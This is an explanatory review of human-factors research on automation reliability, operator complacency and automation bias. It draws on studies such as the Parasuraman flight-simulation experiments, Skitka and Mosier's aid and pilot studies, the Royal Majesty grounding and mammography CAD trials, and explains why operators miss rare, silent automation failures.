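# Automation reliability, complacency and the detection of rare automation failures

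## What is an operator asked to do when a machine does the work?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people once did, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, keeping a chemical reactor at the right temperature or watching a patient's heartbeat. It seldom removes people altogether. An operator, such as a pilot, a nurse or a control room technician, still sets the machine up, watches it run and steps in when it goes wrong. When the machine hardly ever goes wrong, operators tend to miss the few failures that occur. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have been trying for more than forty years to explain why and to find remedies.

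### Supervisory control

Some cars can hold their lane and keep their distance on a motorway. The driver chooses a speed and a gap to the car in front, and a computer then controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The driver is still responsible, and has to steer if the lane markings disappear at roadworks.

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person instructs and watches a computer, which does the moment-to-moment controlling. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit the concept to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 also proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from fully manual work to full automation. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has published a breakdown of the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning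 from experience. In an automated car, planning and programming take a minute or so, while monitoring takes the whole journey. The need to diagnose or intervene may not come up for months.

Work of this kind was already common four decades ago. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found it in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban railways, deep-sea robots, computer-aided factories and the monitoring of hospital patients. They noted that the operator's decisions can have very serious consequences, and that to perform well the operator must take in a great deal of information quickly and draw fairly complex inferences from it. The operator may have to do this after hours of watching a steady dial.

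### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the two halves of the job fit together so badly. She wrote mostly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, she argued, and therefore try to eliminate the operator. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about how to support the person doing them.

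The operator is left with two tasks, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skill needed to take over. An experienced plant operator moves a process from one level to another with few actions, and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects, and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills like this decline without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform almost like a novice when taking over. An operator who is out of practice also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. By the time the operator takes over, something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has less skill and a heavier workload.

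Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Besides skill and general knowledge, an operator needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Researchers now use the term situation awareness for knowing the current state of a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has been out of the control loop lacks this awareness, and a fast emergency leaves too little time to develop it.

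Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless, although it looks like the easier of the two jobs because the operator only has to call for help if something seems wrong. She relied on vigilance studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, in which people watched for rare signals. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make the operator keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

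Her second argument about monitoring does not depend on attention. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be adequate for that if it was inadequate for making the decisions.

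These arguments are not equally strong. Bainbridge reported no experiment. The studies she cited on manual skill compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and she reasonably inferred from them that an expert can become a novice again. Her phrase "humanly impossible" overstates the evidence on monitoring. A vigilance decrement means that people catch a smaller share of signals over time, but that share may still be large. Operators also don't always leave the work to the machine. She mentioned a study by Ephrath in which computer aiding made the whole system perform worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She also knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process back to manual unless managers were present.

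The argument about checking also has a limit, because it holds only where the operator would have to redo the computer's work to check it. Plenty of automated output is easier to check than to produce. A navigator, for example, can compare a computed position with a lighthouse. People miss failures in these cases too, and the standard example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship's GPS receiver lost its satellite data about an hour out of Bermuda in June 1995. It fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and can be thrown off by wind and current. The receiver gave a one-second burst of chirps and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small display. None of the watch officers noticed the letters before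 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket the following night, about 17 miles from where they thought it was.

### Reliability and degree of automation

People often call a system like the ship's "highly automated", which blurs two properties. One is automation reliability, the share of cases that the automation handles correctly. An automation failure is a case that it misses or gets wrong. If a system handles *N* cases with reliability *r*, the operator should expect about *N*(1 − *r*) failures. Suppose a hospital aid screens 200 sets of readings per shift. At 90 per cent reliability, it gets about 20 wrong every shift, and a nurse soon learns to check its results. At 99.9 per cent, it gets about one wrong every five shifts, and the nurse may go a working week without meeting a failure. The second aid is better, but it gives the nurse far less practice at catching its mistakes, and experiments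 have found that people tend to catch a smaller share of failures when automation is more reliable.

The other property is the degree of automation: how much of a task the machine takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, pointed out that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and they offered a model for deciding which functions a designer should automate and how far. The model divides a task into four stages, which a hospital ward can illustrate:

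- Gathering information. A monitor sounds an alert when a patient's readings become abnormal.
- Analysing it. A program combines the readings into a diagnosis.
- Choosing an action. A program recommends a treatment.
- Carrying it out. An infusion pump delivers the drug.

The degree of automation can also vary within a single stage. At the third stage, a program might list several treatments for the doctor to choose from, suggest just one, or start the treatment unless the doctor vetoes it. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it reaches a later stage or a higher level within a stage. This definition only gives an order. No scale exists for comparing a program that makes the whole diagnosis and stops there with one that offers weak hints about both diagnosis and treatment. The stages can also be automated independently. A doctor can accept a fully automatic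 diagnosis and then choose the treatment unaided, or diagnose by hand and let a program choose the treatment.

A system can be reliable without being highly automated, and the reverse. A bedside alarm that responds correctly 999 times in 1,000 but does nothing except ring is very reliable and has a low degree of automation. A pump that sets and delivers doses without asking anyone, but chooses the wrong dose one time in twenty, has a high degree of automation and poor reliability. High reliability and a high degree of automation may also cause problems for the operator for different reasons. Rare failures give the operator little reason to check the machine, while a machine that does more of the task leaves the operator less involved in it. This loss of involvement underlies the lumberjack effect, the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and worsens performance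 when the automation fails.

Accidents are poor evidence for telling these influences apart. The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* steered the ship along its programmed track by itself, and the GPS had served the crew well for more than three years. Either or both could have made the officers complacent. Separating these influences requires experiments that change one and hold the other constant.

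### Obvious and silent failures

How a failure shows itself is a third matter, independent of how often failures happen and how much the machine does. Sometimes the automation obviously stops, as when a pump halts and beeps or an autopilot disconnects with a warning tone. The operator knows at once that something is wrong and has to take over. Researchers then measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does the task by hand after the automation has stopped working. How well the operator can respond depends largely on the time available. Bainbridge thought that a fault that develops within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, needs a reliable automatic response, and that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable. With several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening before acting.

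A silent failure gives no signal that anything is wrong, as when a pump runs at the wrong rate while its display looks normal. The operator must first notice the failure, so the natural measure is the detection rate, the share of automation failures that the operator notices in time. Manual skill is no use until the operator has noticed. Researchers therefore learn little about detection from an experiment that announces the failure, or about recovery from one that only asks people to spot errors.

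Good automation can hide an otherwise obvious fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak while an automatic controller is holding its level steady. The controller opens the inlet valve further as the leak grows, so the operator sees a constant level until the valve is fully open and the tank starts to empty. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. She advised designers against machines that degrade gracefully, a quality people usually admire, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

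Alarms are the usual answer to silent failures, but they can fail silently too. The *Royal Majesty* had a loud alarm meant to sound when the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. NTSB investigators found that once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, it used the same heading and speed inputs as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. The failure was not completely silent, because the chirps had sounded and the letters stayed on the display. But after the first second, nothing would have caught the attention of an officer who was not already looking for it. Real failures are often partly silent in this way.

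### Names for what goes wrong

Researchers sort the resulting mistakes by what the automation did. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a nurse may do nothing for a deteriorating patient because the monitor did not sound an alarm. A commission error is acting on wrong advice or a false alert, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that a program recommended but the patient's chart rules out.

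Complacency means checking automation less than some standard requires, and so missing failures or noticing them late. The definition needs a standard because nobody can check everything all the time. On the *Royal Majesty*, the standard was the traditional practice of using at least two independent sources of position. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot was not an independent check. A second radio-navigation system on the bridge was showing the right position when the ship grounded.

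Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It overlaps with complacency, and one lapse can count as both. Automation bias can also occur when the operator already has contrary evidence. Lookouts on the *Royal Majesty* reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "sailing the map display instead of using navigation aids or lookout information".

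A bad outcome alone does not justify either term, because an operator who checks exactly as often as the standard requires can still be looking at the wrong instrument when the failure occurs.

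## Do people miss more failures when automation is more reliable?

People tend to catch a smaller share of automation failures when the automation is more reliable, at least if they have other work to do at the same time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is weak evidence for this, though researchers often cite it as proof. Its large effect came from keeping reliability constant, whether high or low. Other studies, several of which used the same laboratory task, provide better evidence on the level of reliability.

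### The flight-simulation task

The task is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation that Comstock and Arnegard wrote for NASA. It runs on an ordinary computer, and the volunteers are usually not pilots. They do three jobs at once, each in its own window. In the tracking window, they use a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre. In the fuel window, they switch pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, while the flow rates vary and a pump occasionally stops working for a minute. In the third window, they watch four temperature and pressure gauges and have to notice when one goes out of range.

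In the complacency experiments, volunteers do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine monitors the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the routine. Normally, each pointer hovers around the middle of its scale and a green "OK" light is on. When a malfunction occurs, the pointer shifts to hover around a point off the middle. If the routine catches the malfunction, a red light comes on and the computer corrects the fault within four seconds, during which the volunteer's keys do nothing.

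If the routine misses the malfunction, the failure is silent, and the only light on the panel stays green, wrongly indicating that all is well. The volunteer has ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. After a correct press, the pointer jumps back to the centre. If nobody presses the key, the fault clears by itself after the ten seconds, so a volunteer who misses a failure may never know it happened.

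### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman and colleagues first ran the experiment with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. At the high setting, the automated routine caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) and left two for the volunteer. At the low setting, it caught nine (56.25 per cent) and left seven. Six volunteers always worked with the high setting and six always worked with the low one. For the other twelve, reliability switched between the two settings every ten minutes.

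Both halves therefore had the same average reliability, about 72 per cent, and the same average number of failures to find, so a difference between them could not arise simply because one had more failures. The experimenters expected constant reliability to be worse. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that opinion if the device keeps behaving in the same way.

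Each volunteer completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told the volunteers to concentrate on tracking and fuel because an automated routine was monitoring the gauges. They also said that the routine was not completely reliable and that the volunteers had to catch whatever it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, the group with changing reliability caught more failures, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80 per cent of them. Detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. Over the whole experiment, the 1993 article reports detection rates of 82 per cent with changing reliability and 33 per cent with constant reliability.

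Several other explanations do not fit the data. Both groups had caught nearly all the malfunctions, and about equally many, when they watched the gauges by hand during practice. The better group was not slower to respond, and it did not neglect the tracking or the fuel. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the routine off, leaving the volunteers to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The people with constant reliability improved but still caught fewer than the other group.

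The 1993 article also reports a second experiment, in which the volunteers had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly every failure, whether or not reliability varied. (The article lists 40 participants in total, so the second experiment had 16 if the other 24 are the people from 1992.) Constant reliability impaired detection only when tracking and fuel management also required the volunteers' attention.

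None of this shows that higher reliability makes people miss more failures. The six volunteers with the constant high setting did not differ significantly from the six with the constant low setting, even though the low setting missed nearly half of the faults. This somewhat surprised the experimenters.

The comparison was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of reliability. Each group had six people, and at the high setting each person had only two failures to find per block, so their score for a block had to be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

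### Studies that changed the level

May and colleagues (1993) varied the level of reliability and found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower. Even at low reliability, they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand. This suggests that handing a task over to automation is enough to make people miss more failures, and that higher reliability adds to the effect.

In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto closely repeated the constant-versus-changing experiment, again with 24 people in four groups of six. This time the level of reliability mattered, and people whose automation always had high reliability caught a smaller share of failures than any other group. People whose automation always had low reliability did about as well as those whose automation changed in reliability.

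Bagheri and Jamieson checked whether the high-setting group had done badly only because it had so few failures to find. Vigilance experiments had shown that people are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare. So they compared the blocks in which the changing automation was 87.5 per cent reliable with the same blocks in the constant high group. Both groups had two failures to find in these blocks, but the people with changing automation did much better. At the low setting, the constant and changing groups did not differ significantly.

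These results suggest that people miss the most failures when automation is reliable and its reliability never varies. Periods of poor performance seem to keep people checking after the automation improves again. Engineers rarely build in such periods on purpose, so the condition with constant high reliability most resembles good equipment in use.

Bagheri and Jamieson could not explain why their low-setting group did so much better than the one in the 1993 study. They suspected that they were missing some detail of the original procedure. Their eye-movement and trust measurements also made them doubt that "complacency" was the right word for what they saw.

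A larger experiment supports their finding about the level of reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, of Banaras Hindu University, tested 120 non-pilots on a similar flight simulation with automation of low, moderate and high reliability, and gave them either 30 or 60 minutes of training with it. Constant high reliability increased complacency, which the researchers defined as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. The volunteers also found the work less demanding as the sessions went on.

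All these reliability levels are far below what a buyer would accept in a cockpit. Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), reported two studies at levels he considered realistic. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. High reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and for highly reliable systems the impairment grew as they gained experience. It was also worse when the monitoring took more thought. In the second study, he tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. He and his supervisor, Mark Scerbo, later published the work as a journal article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007).

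Bailey's finding about experience suggests that operators may not get better at monitoring with time. The volunteers in the 1993 experiment used their automation for two hours, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. If people who monitor very reliable equipment keep getting worse over several sessions, a short experiment will understate the problem. Bailey also found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, which is more relevant to why the effect occurs than to how large it is.

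### A smaller share of fewer failures

A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean that more failures get past the operator. If the operator catches a share *d* of the *N*(1 − *r*) failures to be expected, the number that get past both is

*N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*).

More reliable automation fails less often, but a less watchful operator misses a larger share of the failures that remain. Whether the operator and automation together perform better or worse depends on which effect is larger.

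The hospital aid described earlier illustrates the usual result. A nurse who catches 90 per cent of the less reliable aid's 20 errors per shift lets two through. With the more reliable aid, even a nurse who never checked anything would let through only one error every five shifts, a tenth as many.

The hospital could still make a serious mistake if its managers assumed that the nurse would go on catching 90 per cent of the errors. They would expect one uncaught error in 50 shifts, but if the nurse has stopped checking, there will be one in five. The aid has still improved care, but the safety case includes a human check that no longer happens.

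When reliability improves only a little, a person and the automation together can do worse than before. In the flight simulation, moving from the low to the high reliability setting cuts the failures in a ten-minute block from seven to two. A person who catches 80 per cent of the seven misses 1.4 on average. If the same person then catches less than 30 per cent of the two, more than 1.4 get through on average. This calculation treats every failure as equally bad. Developers often fix the common, easy errors first, and if the remaining errors are the strangest or most dangerous, fewer uncaught failures may still do more harm.

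### An experiment that found almost no loss

Before any of these studies, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for the same effect in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* and hardly found it. They worked at the Civil Aeromedical Institute of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning computer aids to warn controllers of possible collisions. Forty students sat for two hours at a console built to resemble a radar unit. It showed sixteen aircraft moving along two flight paths, with a small block of text beside each aircraft giving its altitude and speed. The students had 90 seconds to find each pair of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant repeatedly comparing the numbers. They also had to spot blocks in which three Xs had replaced the altitude, which was easy.

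Half of the students had an aid that displayed an alert whenever it found such a pair. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs that occurred in the two hours, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Its reliability was therefore about 92 per cent, a little above the high setting in the flight simulation. The other 20 students had no aid and saw the same traffic, so Thackray and Touchstone could compare how the two groups handled the same events at the same moments.

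The students with the aid found 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed (two for each of 20 students), and the students without it found 36 of the same 40. All the pairs that students missed in both groups came in the last half-hour. The only significant difference was in how quickly students found the first pair that the aid missed. Those with the aid took 28.2 seconds on average, and those without it took 14.1 seconds. For the second pair, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds.

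This result is consistent with a modest loss, but not with anything like the gap between 33 and 82 per cent. With 40 events on each side, an approximate calculation that treats the events as independent gives a range from about 16 percentage points worse for the aided students to 11 points better.

The difference in setting probably explains most of the disagreement. Thackray and Touchstone's students only watched a screen, with nothing to steer and no tanks to fill, and the 1993 volunteers who only watched the gauges also caught nearly every failure. The instructions also differed. Parasuraman and colleagues told their volunteers to concentrate on the other tasks, whereas Thackray and Touchstone told theirs that backing up the aid was an important part of the job. Thackray and Touchstone thought this might have kept the students alert, and the two groups did report the same effort and attentiveness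 afterwards. The effect of competing work also fits *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that gives attention the central role in complacency.

### A failure on the road

A driver has a stronger reason to intervene than someone watching a gauge on a screen. In *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system* (1999), de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues had twenty people drive both a normal car and an automated one in a simulator. The automated car either led or followed in a platoon, a closely spaced line of cars. The gap to the car in front was one second in one version and a quarter of a second in another, which is about seven metres at 100 kilometres an hour. When the automation failed to work properly in an emergency, only about half of the drivers took over the speed control, although the gap would otherwise shrink to 10 centimetres.

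With twenty drivers, a result of one half is compatible with a true share of roughly a quarter to three quarters. It is also unclear what the other drivers did wrong. Some may not have noticed a problem, while others may have seen the gap closing and expected the car to brake, which would be misplaced trust rather than a failure of detection. De Waard and colleagues set out to test overreliance, and both kinds of driver would count as overreliant, but a louder warning would help only those who had not noticed.

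Later simulator experiments found a similar split. Drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes, and they responded quickly to conspicuous events such as a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car. But despite these frequent events, in some situations they often failed to react when the automation itself failed silently.

### Is the first failure the worst?

If people learn from experience, they should handle the first automation failure worse than later ones, a pattern researchers call the first-failure effect. An operator who has never seen the automation fail has no reason to expect a failure, and seeing one should change that. The effect matters in practice because an operator of very reliable equipment may meet only one or two failures in a career.

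The evidence is mixed, partly because many experiments cannot test whether people miss more failures when automation is more reliable. De Waard and colleagues, for example, tested drivers in one kind of emergency. Their result suggests that people often handle a first failure badly. A first-failure effect would also require the same people to do better on the second and third failures.

Thackray and Touchstone's data do not clearly show a first-failure effect. The aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the aid's first miss and 26.0 seconds to find its second, while the unaided students took 14.1 and 23.9 seconds. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students slowed down over the two-hour session. The first failure came early and the second late, so tiredness would have counteracted any learning from the first.

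The flight simulation is evidence against the rule that the first failure is the worst, which would predict that detection improves after it. By the end of 100 minutes, volunteers with constant high reliability had met 20 failures and those with constant low reliability had met 70. Detection in both groups stayed low throughout, and the gap between them and the group with changing reliability widened.

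How the simulation treats missed faults may explain why the effect did not appear. A volunteer who overlooks a fault sees the pointer return to normal after ten seconds and cannot know what happened. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it or its consequences. The effect is therefore more likely where failures are obvious, such as an autopilot disconnecting, than where they are silent. It should also be stronger where a missed failure causes damage that someone later traces to the machine.

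### From one failure an hour to one in two weeks

Real equipment may fail once in two weeks, or about 80 hours of work in eight-hour shifts, or less often. A failure every 80 hours is 80 times rarer than the aid's misses in Thackray and Touchstone's study, which came once an hour on average, and 960 times rarer than the failures at the high setting in 1993, which came once every five minutes. Any estimate of how well people would catch it is an extrapolation far beyond the range the experiments covered.

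The effect of reliability on detection can only be judged by comparisons within one experiment, because tasks differ between experiments. The flight-simulation volunteers of 1993 had ten seconds to find each failure, and they caught 33 per cent of failures that came every five minutes or more often. Thackray and Touchstone's aided air traffic students had 90 seconds, and they caught 87.5 per cent of failures that came once an hour. Comparing these figures would suggest that people get better as failures become rarer, but the studies that changed the level of reliability found the reverse.

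Most of those comparisons suggest that people would often miss very rare failures. Detection fell as reliability rose in studies by May, by Bagheri and Jamieson, and by Singh and colleagues, and Bailey found that it kept falling as people gained experience. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation were between 99 and 100 per cent reliable, though they had tested nothing above 87.5 per cent. Laboratory volunteers also know that something is likely to happen, because they are in an experiment that lasts an hour or two and have been told that the automation makes mistakes, whereas an operator in the tenth uneventful month of a job has no such reason to expect trouble.

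Some features of real work should make failures easier to catch. A fault in a plant or on a ship seldom disappears after ten seconds. The error on the *Royal Majesty* lasted more than a day, which gave the officers many chances to notice it, although they took none of them. Colleagues, other instruments and the physical consequences of a fault can all bring it to light. Operators are usually trained, and they may care more about the result than a student does about a gauge. (Some researchers have given the same flight simulation to pilots, to see whether experience protects them.)

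It is therefore reasonable to expect operators to catch a smaller share of failures that occur once every two weeks than of failures that occur once an hour, if the work and the time to respond are the same and other tasks compete for their attention. The size of the difference is unknown, and these experiments are consistent with operators catching anywhere from half of the rarer failures to almost none.

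Measuring the detection rate directly would be slow. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 96 observed failures if the rate is near one half. At one failure per 80 hours, that requires about 7,700 hours of supervised work, or nearly four years for one person working full time. More operators could finish sooner, but the total hours would be the same. Thackray and Touchstone thought in 1989 that a definitive answer might require lengthy field studies, in which researchers introduce infrequent errors into real work or a highly realistic simulation of it.

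## What happens when an automated aid stays silent or gives wrong advice?

The automated routine in the flight simulation corrected faults without involving the volunteer. Many aids in cockpits and hospitals only display a warning or recommend an action, and the operator decides what to do. The operator may miss a problem because the aid stays silent, which is an omission error, or act on a false warning or wrong recommendation, which is a commission error. Psychologists began to measure both errors in the 1990s and found that people often made them even when the correct information was on the same screen.

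### Students with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people with a monitoring aid miss events that people without one notice. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students also had an aid that displayed a message about each event and the response to make.

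The aid stayed silent at six of the 100 events in the flights and recommended the wrong response at six others, so it was right about 88. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards, everyone in the aided group remembered that the gauges were accurate.

Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events at which it stayed silent, or 41 per cent. Students without it failed to respond to an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. Both groups saw the same events, so the difference cannot be due to how rare or how visible the events were. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

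On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Still, those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds. Those who gave higher estimates of how often its advice was wrong made fewer. These are correlations among 39 people, and they answered the questions after the flights, so their errors may have shaped their answers.

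The 3 per cent figure slightly understates the unaided group's errors, because Skitka and her colleagues counted any response to one of the six events as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. If only correct responses are counted, the unaided students failed on about 18 per cent of the 88 ordinary events. The statistics for the omission comparison also correspond to 64 students instead of 80, which suggests that some data were missing. Neither point could plausibly explain the gap of 38 percentage points.

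The published abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect one, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, the aided students did better, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. At the same rates of gain and loss, an aid that was wrong about one event in five would have given no net benefit. People would probably rely less on an aid that bad, so the real threshold may differ. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. That conclusion depends on whether the events that cockpit automation gets wrong are the ones that matter most.

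Skitka repeated the aided half of the experiment with 144 students, varying their training, whether they worked in pairs and whether the display prompted them to verify each message. Across conditions, they averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each type, or 31 and 54 per cent. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, but still too high for someone whose job is to catch the aid's mistakes.

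### Pilots and a false fire warning

Students have little training and little at stake, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation failed to carry out or announce something, and at one point it displayed a false engine fire warning.

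The pilots missed 55 per cent of the failures that the automation did not announce. Every pilot who received the false fire warning shut down the engine, although there were no other signs of a fire. When asked about the decision afterwards, 67 per cent of the pilots remembered confirming evidence that the simulator had never shown them.

The pilots' omission rate alone is weak evidence of how automation affects pilots, because no comparison group flew the same scenarios without it. The student experiment, a year later, included a group without automation. The two omission rates don't show that pilots are worse than students at detecting failures, because the pilots had different failures to find in a different simulator.

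The fire warning is also a special case because ignoring a real engine fire could kill everyone on board, whereas an airliner can usually continue safely with one engine shut down. A pilot might therefore reasonably act on a warning that was probably false. But this does not defend pilots who remember seeing the other signs of fire, because they did not notice that the signs were missing and choose to be cautious. A real fire normally produces several indications together, so the pilots may have imagined the missing ones, either during the event or when they described it later.

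Because of these false memories, a pilot who tells an incident investigator "I checked the other instruments, and they agreed" may be sincere but wrong. Mosier and colleagues could compare the pilots' accounts with what the simulator had displayed, and investigators need a similar record. The study also examined whether pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked more, which is relevant to reducing missed failures.

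### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

In breast screening, a film reader examines X-ray images, called mammograms, and decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that might be abnormal, to draw the reader's attention to anything they might overlook. The reader then judges whether each marked area looks like cancer.

A British trial of one such tool, R2 ImageChecker, found that it made no significant difference to how many cancers 50 readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. Such an average can hide harm, because a tool may help readers catch the cancers it marks but make them more likely to miss the cancers it doesn't mark. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a new set of mammograms with many more for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided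 detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*.

Their set had 60 cases, 30 of them women with cancer. The tool had marked only ten of the cancers correctly, put marks in the wrong place on 11 and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial went through the set with the tool's output. The researchers did not tell them that the tool would perform much worse than before. The readers recalled 52 per cent of the women with cancer, compared with 76 per cent when readers used the tool in the trial.

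The researchers had not planned a comparison without the tool, but such a poor result could have meant only that the cancers were hard to see. So they showed the same films to 19 other readers without the computer output. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

| Type of case | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
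| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cancers were hard to detect, since even readers without the tool missed more than half of those it had left unmarked, but readers with the tool missed far more. Six experienced readers later judged the cancers individually, and from their comments the researchers concluded that six cancers were probably impossible to detect on the films. With those six excluded, readers with the tool caught 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers and readers without it caught 54 per cent. The difference for the wrongly marked cancers also remained significant.

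Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing the first result, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. If radiologists are the better readers, this should have favoured the group with the tool, which did worse. Some other difference between the readers could still have contributed to the result, and only a randomised study could exclude that.

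The bottom row of the table helps to explain the effect of the missing marks. When there was no cancer and the tool made no marks, readers with the tool wrongly recalled 6 per cent of the women, compared with 12 per cent for readers without it. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers with it recalled 21 per cent of the cases, compared with 46 per cent for readers without it. Recalls therefore fell by about half in both kinds of unmarked case, so fewer healthy women were recalled unnecessarily but more of the unmarked cancers were missed. This is what one would expect if the absence of marks made readers more willing to pass any film, whether or not it showed a cancer.

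The tool missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30 per cent in the trial, but the readers apparently did not realise how badly it was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as in the trial, and five said its marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

This study shows what can happen on a difficult set of films in which half the women have cancer. The researchers warned against applying its figures to clinics, where cancer is rare and the tool misses a much smaller share of cancers.

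### Why silence reassures people

An aid's silence gives its user information. Suppose that one in 100 checks on a hospital ward coincides with an emergency, and that an alarm sounds in 95 per cent of emergencies and stays silent in 90 per cent of checks when the patient is well. In 10,000 checks, the alarm will stay silent in five of the 100 emergencies and in 8,910 of the 9,900 checks on patients who are well. The chance of an emergency when the alarm is silent is therefore about one in 1,800, compared with one in 100 when the nurse doesn't know whether the alarm has sounded.

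In general, if an aid flags a share *s* of real problems and stays silent on a share *c* of normal cases, then

odds of a problem after silence = odds beforehand × (1 − *s*) / *c*.

The better the aid is at detecting problems, the smaller this fraction and the more reassuring its silence. A nurse who relaxes when the alarm is quiet has drawn a correct conclusion about the average quiet patient. But the five emergencies that the alarm missed are all among the quiet patients, and only the nurse is left to notice them. (Whether the nurse is then wrong to check less often is a separate and disputed question.)

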